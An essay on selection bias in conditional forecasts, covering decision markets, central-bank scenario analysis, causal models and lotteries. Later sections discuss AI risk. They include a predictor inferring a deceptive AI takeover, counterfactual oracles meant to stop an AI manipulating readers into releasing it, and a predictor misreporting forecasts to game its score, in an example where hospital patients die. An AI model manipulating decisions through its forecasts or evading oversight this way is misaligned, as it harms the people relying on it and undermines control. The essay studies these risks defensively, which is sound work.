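A commenter on Dynomight's post conceded that some prices would be inaccurate but defended the market's choices. In the commenter's example, doctors use a conditional market to choose between cancer treatments, one of which is amputating the patient's left leg. There is a 1 per cent chance that scans will show that amputation is the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible idea.

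Suppose the standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients. Amputation cures 95 per cent if the scans are favourable and 5 per cent if they aren't. Only 1 per cent of scans are favourable, so amputation would cure 5.9 per cent overall. A trader can still buy the amputation contract at 50 cents at little risk. If the scans are unfavourable, the doctors will choose the standard treatment and the trader gets the 50 cents back. If they are favourable, the contract is worth 95 cents.

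The same reasoning works at any price below 60 cents. Above 60 cents, the contract would be the most expensive one, and the doctors would amputate even without a favourable scan. The contract would then be worth about 6 cents, so its owner should sell at once. The price could therefore be almost anywhere between 6 and 60 cents. The patient would still get the right treatment, but somebody who saw a price of 55 cents might think that losing a leg was nearly as good as the standard treatment.

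Coin B, by contrast, could stay in the lead and make the market choose badly, because good news was more likely in its case. If the scans had a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the market closed, as in the random version of the two-coin market, and amputation had somehow taken the lead, the contract would be worth only about 7 cents. Favourable scans are too rare to compensate buyers for the risk of an amputation without them. The commenter's defence is therefore more convincing for a very unlikely option than for a close contest, provided that the option is bad.

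Traders can correct the price of a good option that looks unlikely to win, but someone has to believe that the correction will go far enough for the option to be chosen. Suppose a land tax would give the best results but trades far below the income tax. If the government has promised to adopt the policy with the higher price, a trader with enough money can buy land-tax contracts until they take the lead. The government then adopts the tax and the contracts pay out. A trader who can move the price only halfway gets a refund unless others move it the rest of the way.

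If the government hasn't made that promise, buying contracts does not make the tax more likely. In the example, about five countries in a million adopt the one-month land tax, so a trader who bought a million contracts, each 20 cents too cheap, would expect to gain about one dollar in total. At 50 cents each, the contracts would tie up half a million dollars, which could earn $20,000 a year in a savings account at 4 per cent. *Manifold becomes a battleground* uses the same interest rate to argue that traders may not bother to correct a conditional market even when the decision has an even chance of going either way.

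Markets that Ford ran for its employees in the mid-2000s may have had a similar problem. Traders bet on whether new car features would attract customers if Ford tested them in market research. Features whose contracts fell below their starting price never reached the required level of interest, so even those low prices were too high. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test an unpromising feature only if it had a good reason. Ford may also have cancelled bets on features that it never showed to customers, in which case traders had little to gain by pushing a low price lower. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

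Bailey has proposed a different design, in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), that does without refunds. Traders would buy shares in each combination of decision and outcome, and the conditional probability would follow by division:

P(good | A) = P(good and A) / P(A).

This lets traders withdraw some of their profits before the decision. It also shows users how probable the decision is, so a minister would know when a forecast rests on a remote possibility. But when that probability is small, slight price changes have a large effect on the calculation. If "adopted with a good result" trades at 0.3 cents and "adopted with a bad result" at 0.2 cents, the conditional probability of a good result is 60 per cent. A change of a tenth of a cent in the first price moves it to 50 or 67 per cent. Bailey acknowledges that an option with little chance of adoption may attract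 few traders, and that publishing how small the chance is could deter them further.

Changing the rule for paying traders doesn't help either. Dynomight proves this for markets that refund all bets when the final price is below some threshold. Under any payout rule that keeps these refunds, two traders who agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead will value the contract equally, even if they disagree about the other cases, because neither can win or lose money in those. The same holds when a government makes the decision instead of the market price. For the one-month land tax, nearly every case ends in a refund.

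The commenter's fix therefore works for a minister who has handed the decision to a market and only wants to avoid a terrible policy, but not for one who wants to know the effect of a policy that nobody expects. If few people trade, the price could be almost anything. If traders do try to get the price right, they will consider the few cases in which their bets go ahead, and in most of those the circumstances are strange.

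### A model with nothing at stake

Unlike a market, a single predictive model doesn't need half a million dollars or a return on its savings to answer a question about the land tax, and it has no other traders to second-guess. But if its data include the rumour about Tesla's chair, and a user tells it that the board has fired Musk, it should draw the same inference as traders would and lower its forecast of the share price.

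The model also lacks the protection in the amputation example, where a trader would sell because they would lose money if a bad option took the lead. The model loses nothing if a minister acts on its misleading forecast.

Training corrects a model somewhat as profits and losses correct a trader, since developers adjust the model whenever it predicts its data badly. But those data will include very few countries that changed their main tax within a month, so they can do little to correct a forecast about such a change. Similarly, a trader whose trade is refunded loses no money for a mistake. The few examples that do exist also reflect the countries' reasons for making the change. And if the model forecasts a collapse and the minister drops the tax, nobody will find out whether the forecast was a good guide to the tax's effects.

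The minister could use a version of Hanson's main remedy by promising to adopt whichever tax the model rates more highly and including this promise in the question. Adoption would then depend on the model's own forecast, so the model could infer nothing about the country from it, and the difference between the two forecasts would be the true effect of the land tax. This works only if the model predicts that the minister will keep the promise. But it is also unusual for a government to replace its main tax within a month because a computer program recommended it, and a model might reasonably infer that an AI controls the government.

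## An unusual interest rate path: holding the reasons fixed

The minister's mistake can also arise with a central bank's statistical model, even when no coup or AI is involved. Suppose the bank's economists ask what would happen to output and inflation if the interest rate stayed unusually low for two years. A standard model would probably predict that both would be weak. Central banks usually cut rates when the economy is in trouble, so the model infers from the low rate that it is.

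Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez show this with American data in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2018, revised 2020; *Journal of Monetary Economics*, 2021). At the end of 2019, the Federal Reserve's main rate stood between 1.5 and 1.75 per cent. They consider a cut to 1 per cent that lasts two years. Conditioned on this path alone, their model forecasts lower growth and inflation than it does without any premise. When they attribute the same path to the Fed's own policy choices, it forecasts higher growth and inflation.

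In slides for a Bank of England conference, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues attribute the first result to this inference from low rates to a weak economy.

The public can reason this way too, and the Fed has tried to prevent it. In September 2012 it announced that it expected to keep its rate very low until mid-2015. According to the minutes, the new wording was meant to show that the committee intended to support a stronger recovery and wasn't predicting a weak economy. Economists call an announcement *Delphic* if it reveals what the central bank expects to happen, and *Odyssean* if it commits the bank to a course whatever happens.

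### One cut, three explanations

A small model with invented numbers shows how the forecast changes sign. Let x be the part of an unexpected rate change that is the bank's normal response to the economy, and m the part the bank chooses independently of the economy. The total change is i = x + m. In the past, x accounted for 80 per cent of the variance of these changes and m for 20 per cent.

A strong economy raises both growth and the rate, so each point of x comes with an extra point of growth. Each point of m lowers growth by half a point. The change in growth is therefore

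g = x − 0.5m.

If both parts follow normal distributions and the model's only information is that the rate is one point lower than expected, its best estimate splits that point between the parts in proportion to their variances. The estimates are x = −0.8 and m = −0.2, so the growth forecast is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7.

| Explanation for the one-point cut | x | m | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest mixture | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
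| The bank's choice alone | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| A weak economy alone | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also ran a purely Delphic scenario, which corresponds to the last row. Output and inflation were even lower than in the ordinary conditional forecast, because the scenario ruled out looser policy as a reason for any of the cut.

The land-tax model switched to a different kind of explanation, a coup, once ordinary politics became unlikely enough. This model is linear with normally distributed shocks, so a larger cut only implies a weaker economy. It attributes 80 per cent of any cut to economic weakness, however large the cut is, so a three-point cut gives a forecast of −2.1. The bias grows in proportion to the cut, and there is no probability floor.

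### Attributing the path to policy

The models in these exercises are *vector autoregressions*, which predict several economic series together from the recent values of all of them. Anything that the past doesn't predict is a shock. In symbols, the future values y are

y = b + M′ε,

where b is the forecast if there are no more shocks, ε is the list of future shocks, and M′ converts each shock into its effects on every series. Without a premise, each shock has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

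A premise fixes some of the values in y, such as the interest rate in each of the next eight quarters. Many combinations of shocks would produce that path. An ordinary conditional forecast uses the combination that departs least from the shocks' usual distribution, and any shock may contribute. A *structural scenario* allows only certain *driving* shocks to depart from that distribution. For the Fed's path, these are the monetary policy shocks. All other shocks, including those to demand and supply, keep the probabilities they had before the premise, so the low rate is not treated as evidence about them.

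To do this, economists have to specify which shocks come from policy, using assumptions that an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't need. The data alone can't identify these shocks, because different assignments of causes to shocks fit the data equally well. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues assume, among other things, that an unexpected tightening initially raises the rate and lowers output and inflation. They also assume that such a tightening was the largest single cause of the rate's unexpected movement in late 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker acted sharply against inflation.

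The assumptions still allow a range of models, which makes the causal answer less certain. In the Fed scenario, there is a 5 per cent chance that growth one year ahead will be below −2.0 per cent, compared with a threshold of −1.2 per cent in the forecast without a premise. The chance of negative growth in the third year is 26 per cent in both. The low rate improves the central forecast, but Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' estimates of the effects of monetary policy are uncertain enough that bad outcomes remain about as likely.

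If they instead treat the rate path as certain and set all the other shocks to zero, the chance of negative growth in the third year falls to 0.4 per cent. This is far too optimistic, since cutting interest rates doesn't stop other things from going wrong. Holding the reasons fixed means leaving their probabilities unchanged, including the probability of a recession unrelated to the policy.

The choice of driving shock also matters for other premises. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues take a recession from the Fed's 2019 stress tests of banks, in which output falls for five quarters and unemployment rises to 7 per cent. If a financial shock causes the recession, share prices and bank profits fall much more than if other shocks cause it, and the oil price moves in the opposite direction. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) extends the method to much larger models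 and also finds that the choice of shock changes the predictions.

### Modest interventions

Even when the interest rate path is correctly attributed to policy, the model's prediction can be wrong if the policy is too unusual. The model's equations describe how people behaved under past policy. In an argument known as the *Lucas critique*, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when they realise that policymakers have changed theirs, so the old equations may stop working. For example, firms that trust a central bank to fight inflation will set prices differently once they think it has given up.

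Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, propose a test of whether a hypothetical policy is unusual enough to cause this problem. They distinguish a policy's direct effects, which occur while people believe that the bank is following its usual approach, from the effects of a change in that belief. A policy is *modest* if its direct effects are no larger than those of ordinary policy surprises. For one variable, K months ahead, the statistic is

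Z = Σ Cₛ × ε(K − s) / √(Σ Cₛ²), with s running from 0 to K − 1.

Here ε(K − s) is the policy shock in month K − s, measured in standard deviations, and Cₛ is the effect of a one-unit shock after s months. The numerator adds up the effects of the hypothetical policy. The denominator is the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy shocks would have over the same period. A value near or beyond ±2 is a warning.

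Many small shocks in the same direction can produce a large Z. If every shock had the same permanent effect, a shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation in each of 48 months would give Z = 32 / √48, or 4.6, though no single shock would be unusual.

Leeper and Zha simulate an economy in which the central bank follows one of two regimes, one with average money growth of about 3 per cent a year and the other with about 13 per cent. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from money growth by Bayes' rule. They start 98 per cent sure that the bank is in the low-growth regime. After four years of shocks, each two-thirds of a standard deviation, their confidence has fallen to 4 per cent, and the change in belief cancels nearly all the extra output that the policy would otherwise have produced. If the same total stimulus comes as four very large shocks in the first four months, people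 briefly conclude that the regime has changed and then return to their earlier belief. Four years later, the change in belief has hardly affected output.

The people in this simulated economy also make back inferences, taking an unusual policy as a sign of a new kind of central bank. An economist can stop the forecasting model from using the policy to make inferences about the economy, but cannot stop the public from making inferences about the central bank.

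Leeper and Zha then apply the test to American policy in September 1990, when the Fed's rate was 8.20 per cent. The table gives their statistics for two alternative paths.

| Path of the Fed's rate | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 8.20% for four years | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Raised to 8.70% in October and 8.95% from November to January | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |

The Fed would normally have changed its rate as the economy changed, so keeping it at 8.20 per cent would have taken larger and larger policy shocks, averaging more than two standard deviations in the fourth year. An unchanged rate is therefore a less cautious premise than it sounds, though the Bank of England was publishing forecasts on that basis in 2000.

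The other path passes the test and would still have raised the risk of recession considerably. The model estimated a 53 per cent chance of a recession in 1991 with the higher rate and 27 per cent with the lower rates the Fed actually chose. So a central bank can learn something useful from premises close to its normal behaviour.

But the test isn't reliable. When Leeper and Zha made the two regimes more alike, the four-year stimulus still produced a statistic of 3.3 for output, even though people's beliefs hardly changed. The test can also miss a problem if people already doubt that the current regime will last. It would be hard to run for a land tax adopted within a month, because few countries have a history of small, surprise changes from income tax to land tax to compare it with.

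### Comparing a scenario with a biased coin

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues measure how unusual a premise is by how far it moves the whole distribution of future shocks. They use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With normally distributed shocks, it is

D = ½ × [tr(Σ) + μ′μ − n − ln det(Σ)].

n is the number of future shocks, μ lists their averages in the scenario, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances, and the determinant, det(Σ), approaches zero as the premise leaves less uncertainty about the shocks. If the premise shifts only the averages, D is half the sum of the squared shifts.

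A value of D is hard to interpret, so the paper converts it into the bias of a coin:

q = ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−2D/n))].

A scenario with q = 0.5 is the same as the forecast without a premise. As q approaches 1, the scenario differs from that forecast as much as a coin that nearly always lands heads differs from a fair one. If a premise moves every shock by three-quarters of a standard deviation and changes nothing else, q is 0.83.

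The Fed's two years at 1 per cent also score 0.83, which Antolin-Diaz and colleagues describe as "unlikely but not completely implausible". In their stress tests, the recession caused by a financial shock scores 0.86 and the one caused by other shocks scores 0.68. They attribute the difference to financial recessions being rare in their data, and advise caution about the results.

If a premise fixes the rate exactly, det(Σ) is zero, D is infinite and q is 1, however ordinary the path. In the conference slides, the path in the Fed's own published projections scores 1 when the economists fix it exactly, but only 0.70 when they allow some uncertainty around it. Any exact path has a probability of zero, so a score of 1 for such a path is not informative.

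The conversion also averages over all the shocks. In a model with eight series, like the one for the Fed scenario, a policy shock of two standard deviations in every quarter gives a q of only 0.81 if the other seven shocks behave normally. Under the simplified calculation with permanent effects, Leeper and Zha's statistic would be 5.7 after eight quarters. Their test is therefore better at detecting a policy that the public would notice, but the divergence can also compare premises unrelated to policy. Neither measure gives the size or direction of the selection bias.

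### Averaging over the prior reasons

The structural scenario is a special case of a general remedy, which uses the same prior weights as Skyrms and Lewis's formulas for an act's efficacy:

E[Y | do(A)] = Σ P(r) × E[Y | A, r],

where Y is the outcome, r runs over the reasons for adoption, and do(A) marks adoption as an intervention. An ordinary conditional forecast would use the posterior P(r | A) as the weight. With the land-tax numbers, the prior weights give +11.8 with the tax and +9.8 without it, so the minister gets the true effect of 2 points. In the Fed scenario, the shocks to demand and supply take the place of r.

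The prior should include everything the model can infer about the country before it receives the premise. If tanks are already in the capital, the probability of a coup should be high with or without the tax. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly requires AI systems that simulate possible futures to first infer the hidden circumstances from what they have observed, then predict the result of each option in those same circumstances.

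A minister could try this with an ordinary language model. The minister would first ask how probable a crisis, a coup and the other states are, without mentioning the tax. The minister would then ask for growth forecasts with and without the tax in each state, and average each set by hand, using the probabilities as weights.

This removes only the bias from reasons that are on the list. Suppose one in a thousand countries with ordinary politics is hiding a ruinous public debt. Without the tax, these countries have growth of −10 per cent and the others slightly above 10 per cent, which keeps the average at 10. If the indebted countries have a 1 in 2,000 chance of adopting the tax, they account for half of the adoptions that the original table put under ordinary politics. Given that a country with ordinary politics has adopted the tax, the model now predicts growth of about 2 per cent instead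 of 12. The minister's average over the four listed states comes to 1.9 per cent, so the tax appears to lower growth by almost 8 points. Adding hidden debt to the list would fix this, but only if the minister thinks of including it.

### Causal models and Scientist AI

The formula also requires a growth forecast for a country that adopts the tax during ordinary politics, which almost never happens. The model has to work out that forecast from an understanding of what taxes do, and training it to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will acquire that understanding.

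*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) summarises computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which runs from observations to interventions to what would have happened if things had been different. According to the paper, standard machine-learning models can generally handle only questions about observations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives as a reason that a model trained only to reduce prediction errors often mixes separate mechanisms together, so changing one part of its internal picture may alter others that should stay the same. In the minister's case, switching on the tax might also switch on the hidden debt.

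*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes an AI system called *Scientist AI*. It would have no persistent goals. It would explain its observations with theories in the form of explicit causal models, then use them to estimate the probability of any statement a user asked about. It should be able to answer hypothetical questions. LawZero, the organisation building the system, says in *The Scientist AI* that it models both what is and what might have been.

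In their 2026 paper on an honest predictor, Bengio and colleagues define these causal models precisely. Each variable v has a set of direct causes, called its parents, and a rule that determines v from its parents and some random noise:

v = f(parents of v, noise).

The predictor starts with a broad prior over causal models, for example one that gives more weight to models with short descriptions. Each model contains the information required to apply the averaging formula. An intervention would replace only the rule that determines whether the policy is adopted, so the probability of a coup would stay at its prior value.

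*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which compares its own approach with this proposal, reports that the proposal's training already includes questions in which an intervention sets the predictor's own published output. The predictor therefore doesn't treat that output as evidence about whatever led to it. This would help a minister worried about what the forecast itself revealed. But the land tax is somebody else's decision, so the question about it would also have to specify an intervention.

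*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan relies on conditional probabilities, which capture only associations. The post argues that no amount of data will reveal the correct causal model without causal assumptions or the ability to act.

The objection holds for some data. Suppose two causal models fit every record of past tax reforms equally well, but the land tax adds 2 points to growth in one and subtracts 1 in the other. If the models start out equally probable, they stay that way, and the predictor predicts an average effect of +0.5 however many similar records it reads. The prior over causal models is itself a causal assumption, but here it favours neither model. The objection seems too strong as a claim about everything people have written. Written records include randomised trials and other experiments in which people acted, and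 a predictor could learn from those even if it never acted itself.

Even economists who state their causal assumptions have to be careful about what their forecasts mean. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) predicts the results of announced interest rate paths by attributing the paths to policy shocks. But it does not establish when these forecasts would match what an underlying model of the economy implies under a different policy.

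### Reasons that belong to the policy

The averaging formula holds every reason for adoption at its prior probability, but some reasons are part of what makes a policy work. A land tax normally passes because a majority supports it. If nobody supports the tax, officials may not enforce it, landowners may refuse to pay, and the next parliament may repeal it.

To continue with invented numbers, suppose one country in a thousand has a majority for the land tax. The tax adds 2 points to growth there. In the other countries it lasts a year and costs 1 point in wasted effort. The formula gives an average effect of

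0.001 × 2 − 0.999 × 1 ≈ −1,

which is correct for a tax that appears in the law books of a randomly chosen country. But a minister who intends to win a majority first needs the other figure, +2.

The remedy is to separate the reasons. Let k stand for the background that the minister can't change, such as hidden debt or a planned coup, and s for the way in which the tax would pass, including who supports it. The calculation then becomes

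Σ P(k) × E[Y | A, k, s].

The background keeps its prior probabilities, while the minister specifies s as part of the policy. This works only if the minister could bring about that support. If voters would support the tax only in a crisis, the formula describes a combination of support and background conditions that no minister could produce.

Central banks face a similar choice between announcing a policy in advance and acting without warning. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues compare the two for a plan to make up for years of inflation below the Fed's 2 per cent target. If the Fed can announce part of the policy in advance, its rate falls to about 1.3 per cent and later rises to 4 per cent. If it can use only surprises, its rate has to fall to 1 per cent and later rise to 4.6 per cent to get the same result. In another exercise, which delays the rate rises of 2004 by a year, announcing the policy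 makes little difference in their statistical model but more in a widely used theoretical model. So how a policy is adopted has some effect, but the size of that effect is disputed.

The speed of adoption is also part of the policy. If a country with ordinary politics replaced its income tax within a month, investors would try to work out why. Given only the information in the worked example, they would put an 80 per cent probability on a crisis, a coup, or control by an AI or manipulator. Many might move their money abroad before they learned that none of these had happened, and growth would suffer. Because the fast adoption would cause this loss, a correct forecast has to include the investors' fear, even though it assumes their suspicions are wrong.

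## Choosing the policy by lot

Holding the reasons for adoption fixed works only for reasons that the minister thinks to list. If a lottery chooses a country's policy, nobody needs a list, because the draw doesn't depend on hidden debts, coups or anything else about the country.

Hubinger and colleagues reach this remedy while addressing a different problem, that a forecast can affect what it forecasts. In their example, a model predicts that share prices will fall, its users sell, and prices fall. A model that searches for accurate predictions might then pick whichever one comes true most reliably, regardless of its effect on people. A user could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody looked at the model's output. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model would infer from this premise that a deceptive AI had already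 taken over.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ignore the predictor for ordinary reasons one time in 100,000. Suppose also that a takeover has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that after a takeover there is a 1 in 10 chance that people ignore the predictor. Both routes then have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so given that people ignore the predictor, a takeover is about 50 per cent likely.

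Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people promise in advance to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number. The user then asks the model what happens after that number comes up. If the number has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up, the probability of a takeover falls to about 0.1 per cent, because almost every case of people ignoring the model now results from the draw. The generator has to be truly random, for example a quantum device, so that an AI can't influence the result. The model also needs evidence that people made the promise or were at least willing to, since otherwise the promise would be a strange premise too.

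### Answers that nobody reads

This proposal is closely related to the *counterfactual oracle*, a design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, for an AI system that only answers questions. They feared that a very capable system would write answers that manipulated its readers into releasing it. In their design, each answer has a small chance of *erasure*. After an erasure nobody reads the answer, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened and rewards the system for accuracy. Without an erasure, the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

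R = I × S(F, o),

where I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true average of F. The system therefore does best by answering

o = E[F | erasure],

and it gains nothing from manipulating a reader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the public saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and received a forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error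 on those fell to zero. Its forecasts were still wrong when the public saw them, as they should have been, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

Learning about a policy requires trying it as well as hiding the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the question of whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, a minister who wants to learn about a land tax needs a draw that leads to one.

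Armstrong's later post, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), explains that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can receive news of the erasure as one more observation, which is very close to conditioning a predictive model on a draw. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further and confines erasures to the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Nobody then has to discard a real answer, but the designers need an imagined world they can edit, and an ordinary language model doesn't provide one.

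### A lottery for the land tax

In the worked example, 4,989 of a billion countries adopt the land tax within a month, and the model forecasts growth of −11 per cent for them. Now let every country hold a lottery that month in which the land tax has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and let every government carry out the result. About a million countries adopt the tax because of the lottery, so they make up 99.5 per cent of all adopters. They are a random sample of countries, with average growth of 11.8 per cent. The forecast with the tax becomes

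0.995 × 11.8 + 0.005 × (−11) ≈ 11.7.

Growth without the tax is still 9.8 per cent, so the apparent effect is +1.9, close to the true +2. Coups and manipulators produce as many land taxes as before, but the lottery produces two hundred times as many.

A less likely draw gives less protection if the question mentions only the tax. If the question also mentions the draw, as in "the lottery picked the land tax and the government adopted it", the protection is complete however unlikely the draw was.

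| Chance that the lottery picks the tax | Share of adoptions due to the lottery | Apparent effect, question names only the tax | Apparent effect, question names the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | +1.9 | +2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | +0.9 | +2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | −5.6 | +2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17% | −17.1 | +2 |

The last column stays at +2 because the draw is equally likely in all four states of the country. If the question names only the tax, the model has to infer whether a lottery or a coup was responsible, and with a one-in-a-million draw, the cause will usually be something other than the lottery.

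It is safer for a minister to set up a real lottery before asking the model than to invent one for the prompt. Governments don't choose their main tax by lot, so the model could infer from an invented lottery, instead of from the tax, that the country is strange. If the lottery is set up beforehand, its existence is already one of the facts about the country that the model has to account for.

The forecast also has to include any resistance to a tax that arrived by chance, without majority support.

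### Dice and random rejections

*Decision Selection Bias* quotes a lottery that Hanson suggested for conditional markets in 2006. An organisation would commit to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change its policy. Traders would bet on outcomes conditional on a double one and each result of the coin. A double one has a 1 in 36 chance, so the lottery would lead to the change one time in 72. Prices in these markets should be free of selection bias even if the organisation makes its other decisions for private reasons.

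Hanson considers this very effective but damaging, because the organisation will sometimes make a change it would otherwise have rejected. Occasionally cancelling a change it was going to make does much less damage. He therefore suggests that a government run by conditional markets should randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He says this should give good estimates for not adopting a proposal, but the estimates for adopting it may still be biased.

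When a policy is unlikely, randomly rejecting it corrects the wrong estimate. The forecast without the land tax was already right, at 9.8 per cent, because almost every country goes without it. Random rejection would cancel the tax in about 250 of the 4,989 countries and add them to nearly a billion others that don't have it, but the forecast with the tax would still be −11.

A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision having been random. That condition makes a large difference in the land-tax example. Countries that were about to adopt the tax but lost it in the draw average about −13 per cent growth, because four in five of them have a crisis, a coup, or an AI or manipulator in control. Countries that kept the tax average −11 per cent, so the comparison gives the correct effect of +2 percentage points.

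However, this comparison measures the effect only in the sort of country that adopts the tax. If the tax adds 2 points in ordinary politics and subtracts 6 points everywhere else, the comparison gives −4.4, although the average effect over all countries is +1.9. A minister in an ordinary country would get an estimate that mostly reflects the tax's effect under juntas. A second problem is that a junta is unlikely to let a lottery cancel its tax. Rolling dice avoids the first problem because countries of every kind can then get the tax.

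An organisation could make adopting policies at random less burdensome by holding one lottery for many proposals. It might collect a hundred proposals, open a market on each, carry out five drawn at random and refund the bets on the other ninety-five. Each proposal then has a 5 per cent chance of being carried out, and the organisation gets a hundred forecasts while running only five experiments. This suits small programmes better than national taxes, since a country can't have five main taxes at once.

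### Forecasts that nobody can check

All this assumes that the model reports its actual forecasts, but a model rewarded for accuracy might have an incentive to misreport them. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a decision-maker takes only one of several options, so the outcome can test only the forecast for that option. A scoring rule that rewards honesty about a single event may therefore fail to reward it when there are several options.

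Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One policy has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and another has a 25 per cent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, and the decision-maker always takes the policy with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first policy, and the expected score is

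0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the forecaster claims that the first policy has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the second one. The honest forecast for that policy has an expected score of

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie improves the model's expected score because a 25 per cent chance is easier to predict than a 50 per cent chance, and the lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first policy. Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the best option is chosen.

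The published version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), shows how much harm this could do. In its example, some hospital patients have a 90 per cent risk of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20 per cent. A predictor gets its best score by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital then withholds the care, and the patients die at the predicted rate of 90 per cent.

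It isn't clear that a predictive model would try to change decisions to improve its score, since a model trained only on past data has never improved its score that way. Hudson argues that the behaviour could still develop if a model searches for high-scoring predictions, if competition favours models that manipulate, or if training on past data generalises badly to a setting where predictions have influence. This is a possibility for more capable systems, and its cause is different from that of the inferred coup, which appears even in an honest forecast.

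A lottery helps here too. In 2011 Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed when a market that guides a decision strictly rewards honest forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states the condition, which is that the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. Let π(a) be the chance of taking option a, and S(a) the expected score of the forecast for it. If the scorer divides each score by the chance of the option, the total expected score is

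Σ π(a) × [S(a) / π(a)] = Σ S(a).

The chances cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by making one option look worse than it is. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the payoff as the same, on average, as taking part in a separate prediction market for every option. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster now scores −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25 in total by being honest and −1.48 by lying, because the false forecast of 20 per cent also counts.

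Other methods can get some honest forecasts without a lottery, but they give the minister less information or need special conditions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* has forecasters report simultaneously without seeing one another's reports. Under certain technical conditions, none of them can be sure which option the decision-maker will take, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the draw. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's finding that when reports drive the decision, a scorer can get an honest estimate only of the recommended option's value. The minister would learn how valuable the best tax was, but might learn nothing about the land tax.

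A forecaster may also care about the decision itself. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, with advice from a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor knows what the forecaster stands to gain from the decision, the mayor can offset that interest with payments, so that the forecaster has a reason to be honest. The mayor doesn't need a lottery because everyone will see whether it rains, whichever venue is chosen, whereas nobody can observe what a land tax would have done in a country that kept its income tax.

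### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson proposes a method that lets the decision-maker take the best option every time. Two predictors give forecasts for every policy, and each one's score is its ordinary score minus the other's:

score of predictor 1 = S(forecast 1) − S(forecast 2).

The formula uses only the forecasts for the policy that the decision-maker adopts. If the predictors disagree about a policy, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast.

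Suppose that, for the same two policies, predictor 1 gives the first a 20 per cent chance and predictor 2 honestly gives it 50 per cent. The decision-maker believes predictor 2 and adopts the first policy. After subtracting predictor 2's score, predictor 1's expected score is −0.92 − (−0.69), or about −0.22. Steering the decision toward a more predictable policy wouldn't have helped predictor 1 either, because predictor 2's score would have risen by the same amount. A predictor that overstates the chances of a bad policy may get it adopted, but will then score worse than a rival that gave an honest forecast for it.

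In equilibrium, where neither predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the best policy wins and both forecasts for it are honest. The guarantee for the other policies is weaker. A predictor gains nothing by misreporting them, but usually loses nothing either, although a very bad error would let the other predictor gain by getting that policy adopted. So a minister can rely fully on the land-tax forecast only if the land tax is the best option.

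Hudson shows that adding a lottery extends the stricter guarantee. The decision-maker can draw only from options that would be acceptable if the truth about them were known, and the predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options. Disastrous options need no chance of being chosen, unlike in the design by Chen and colleagues.

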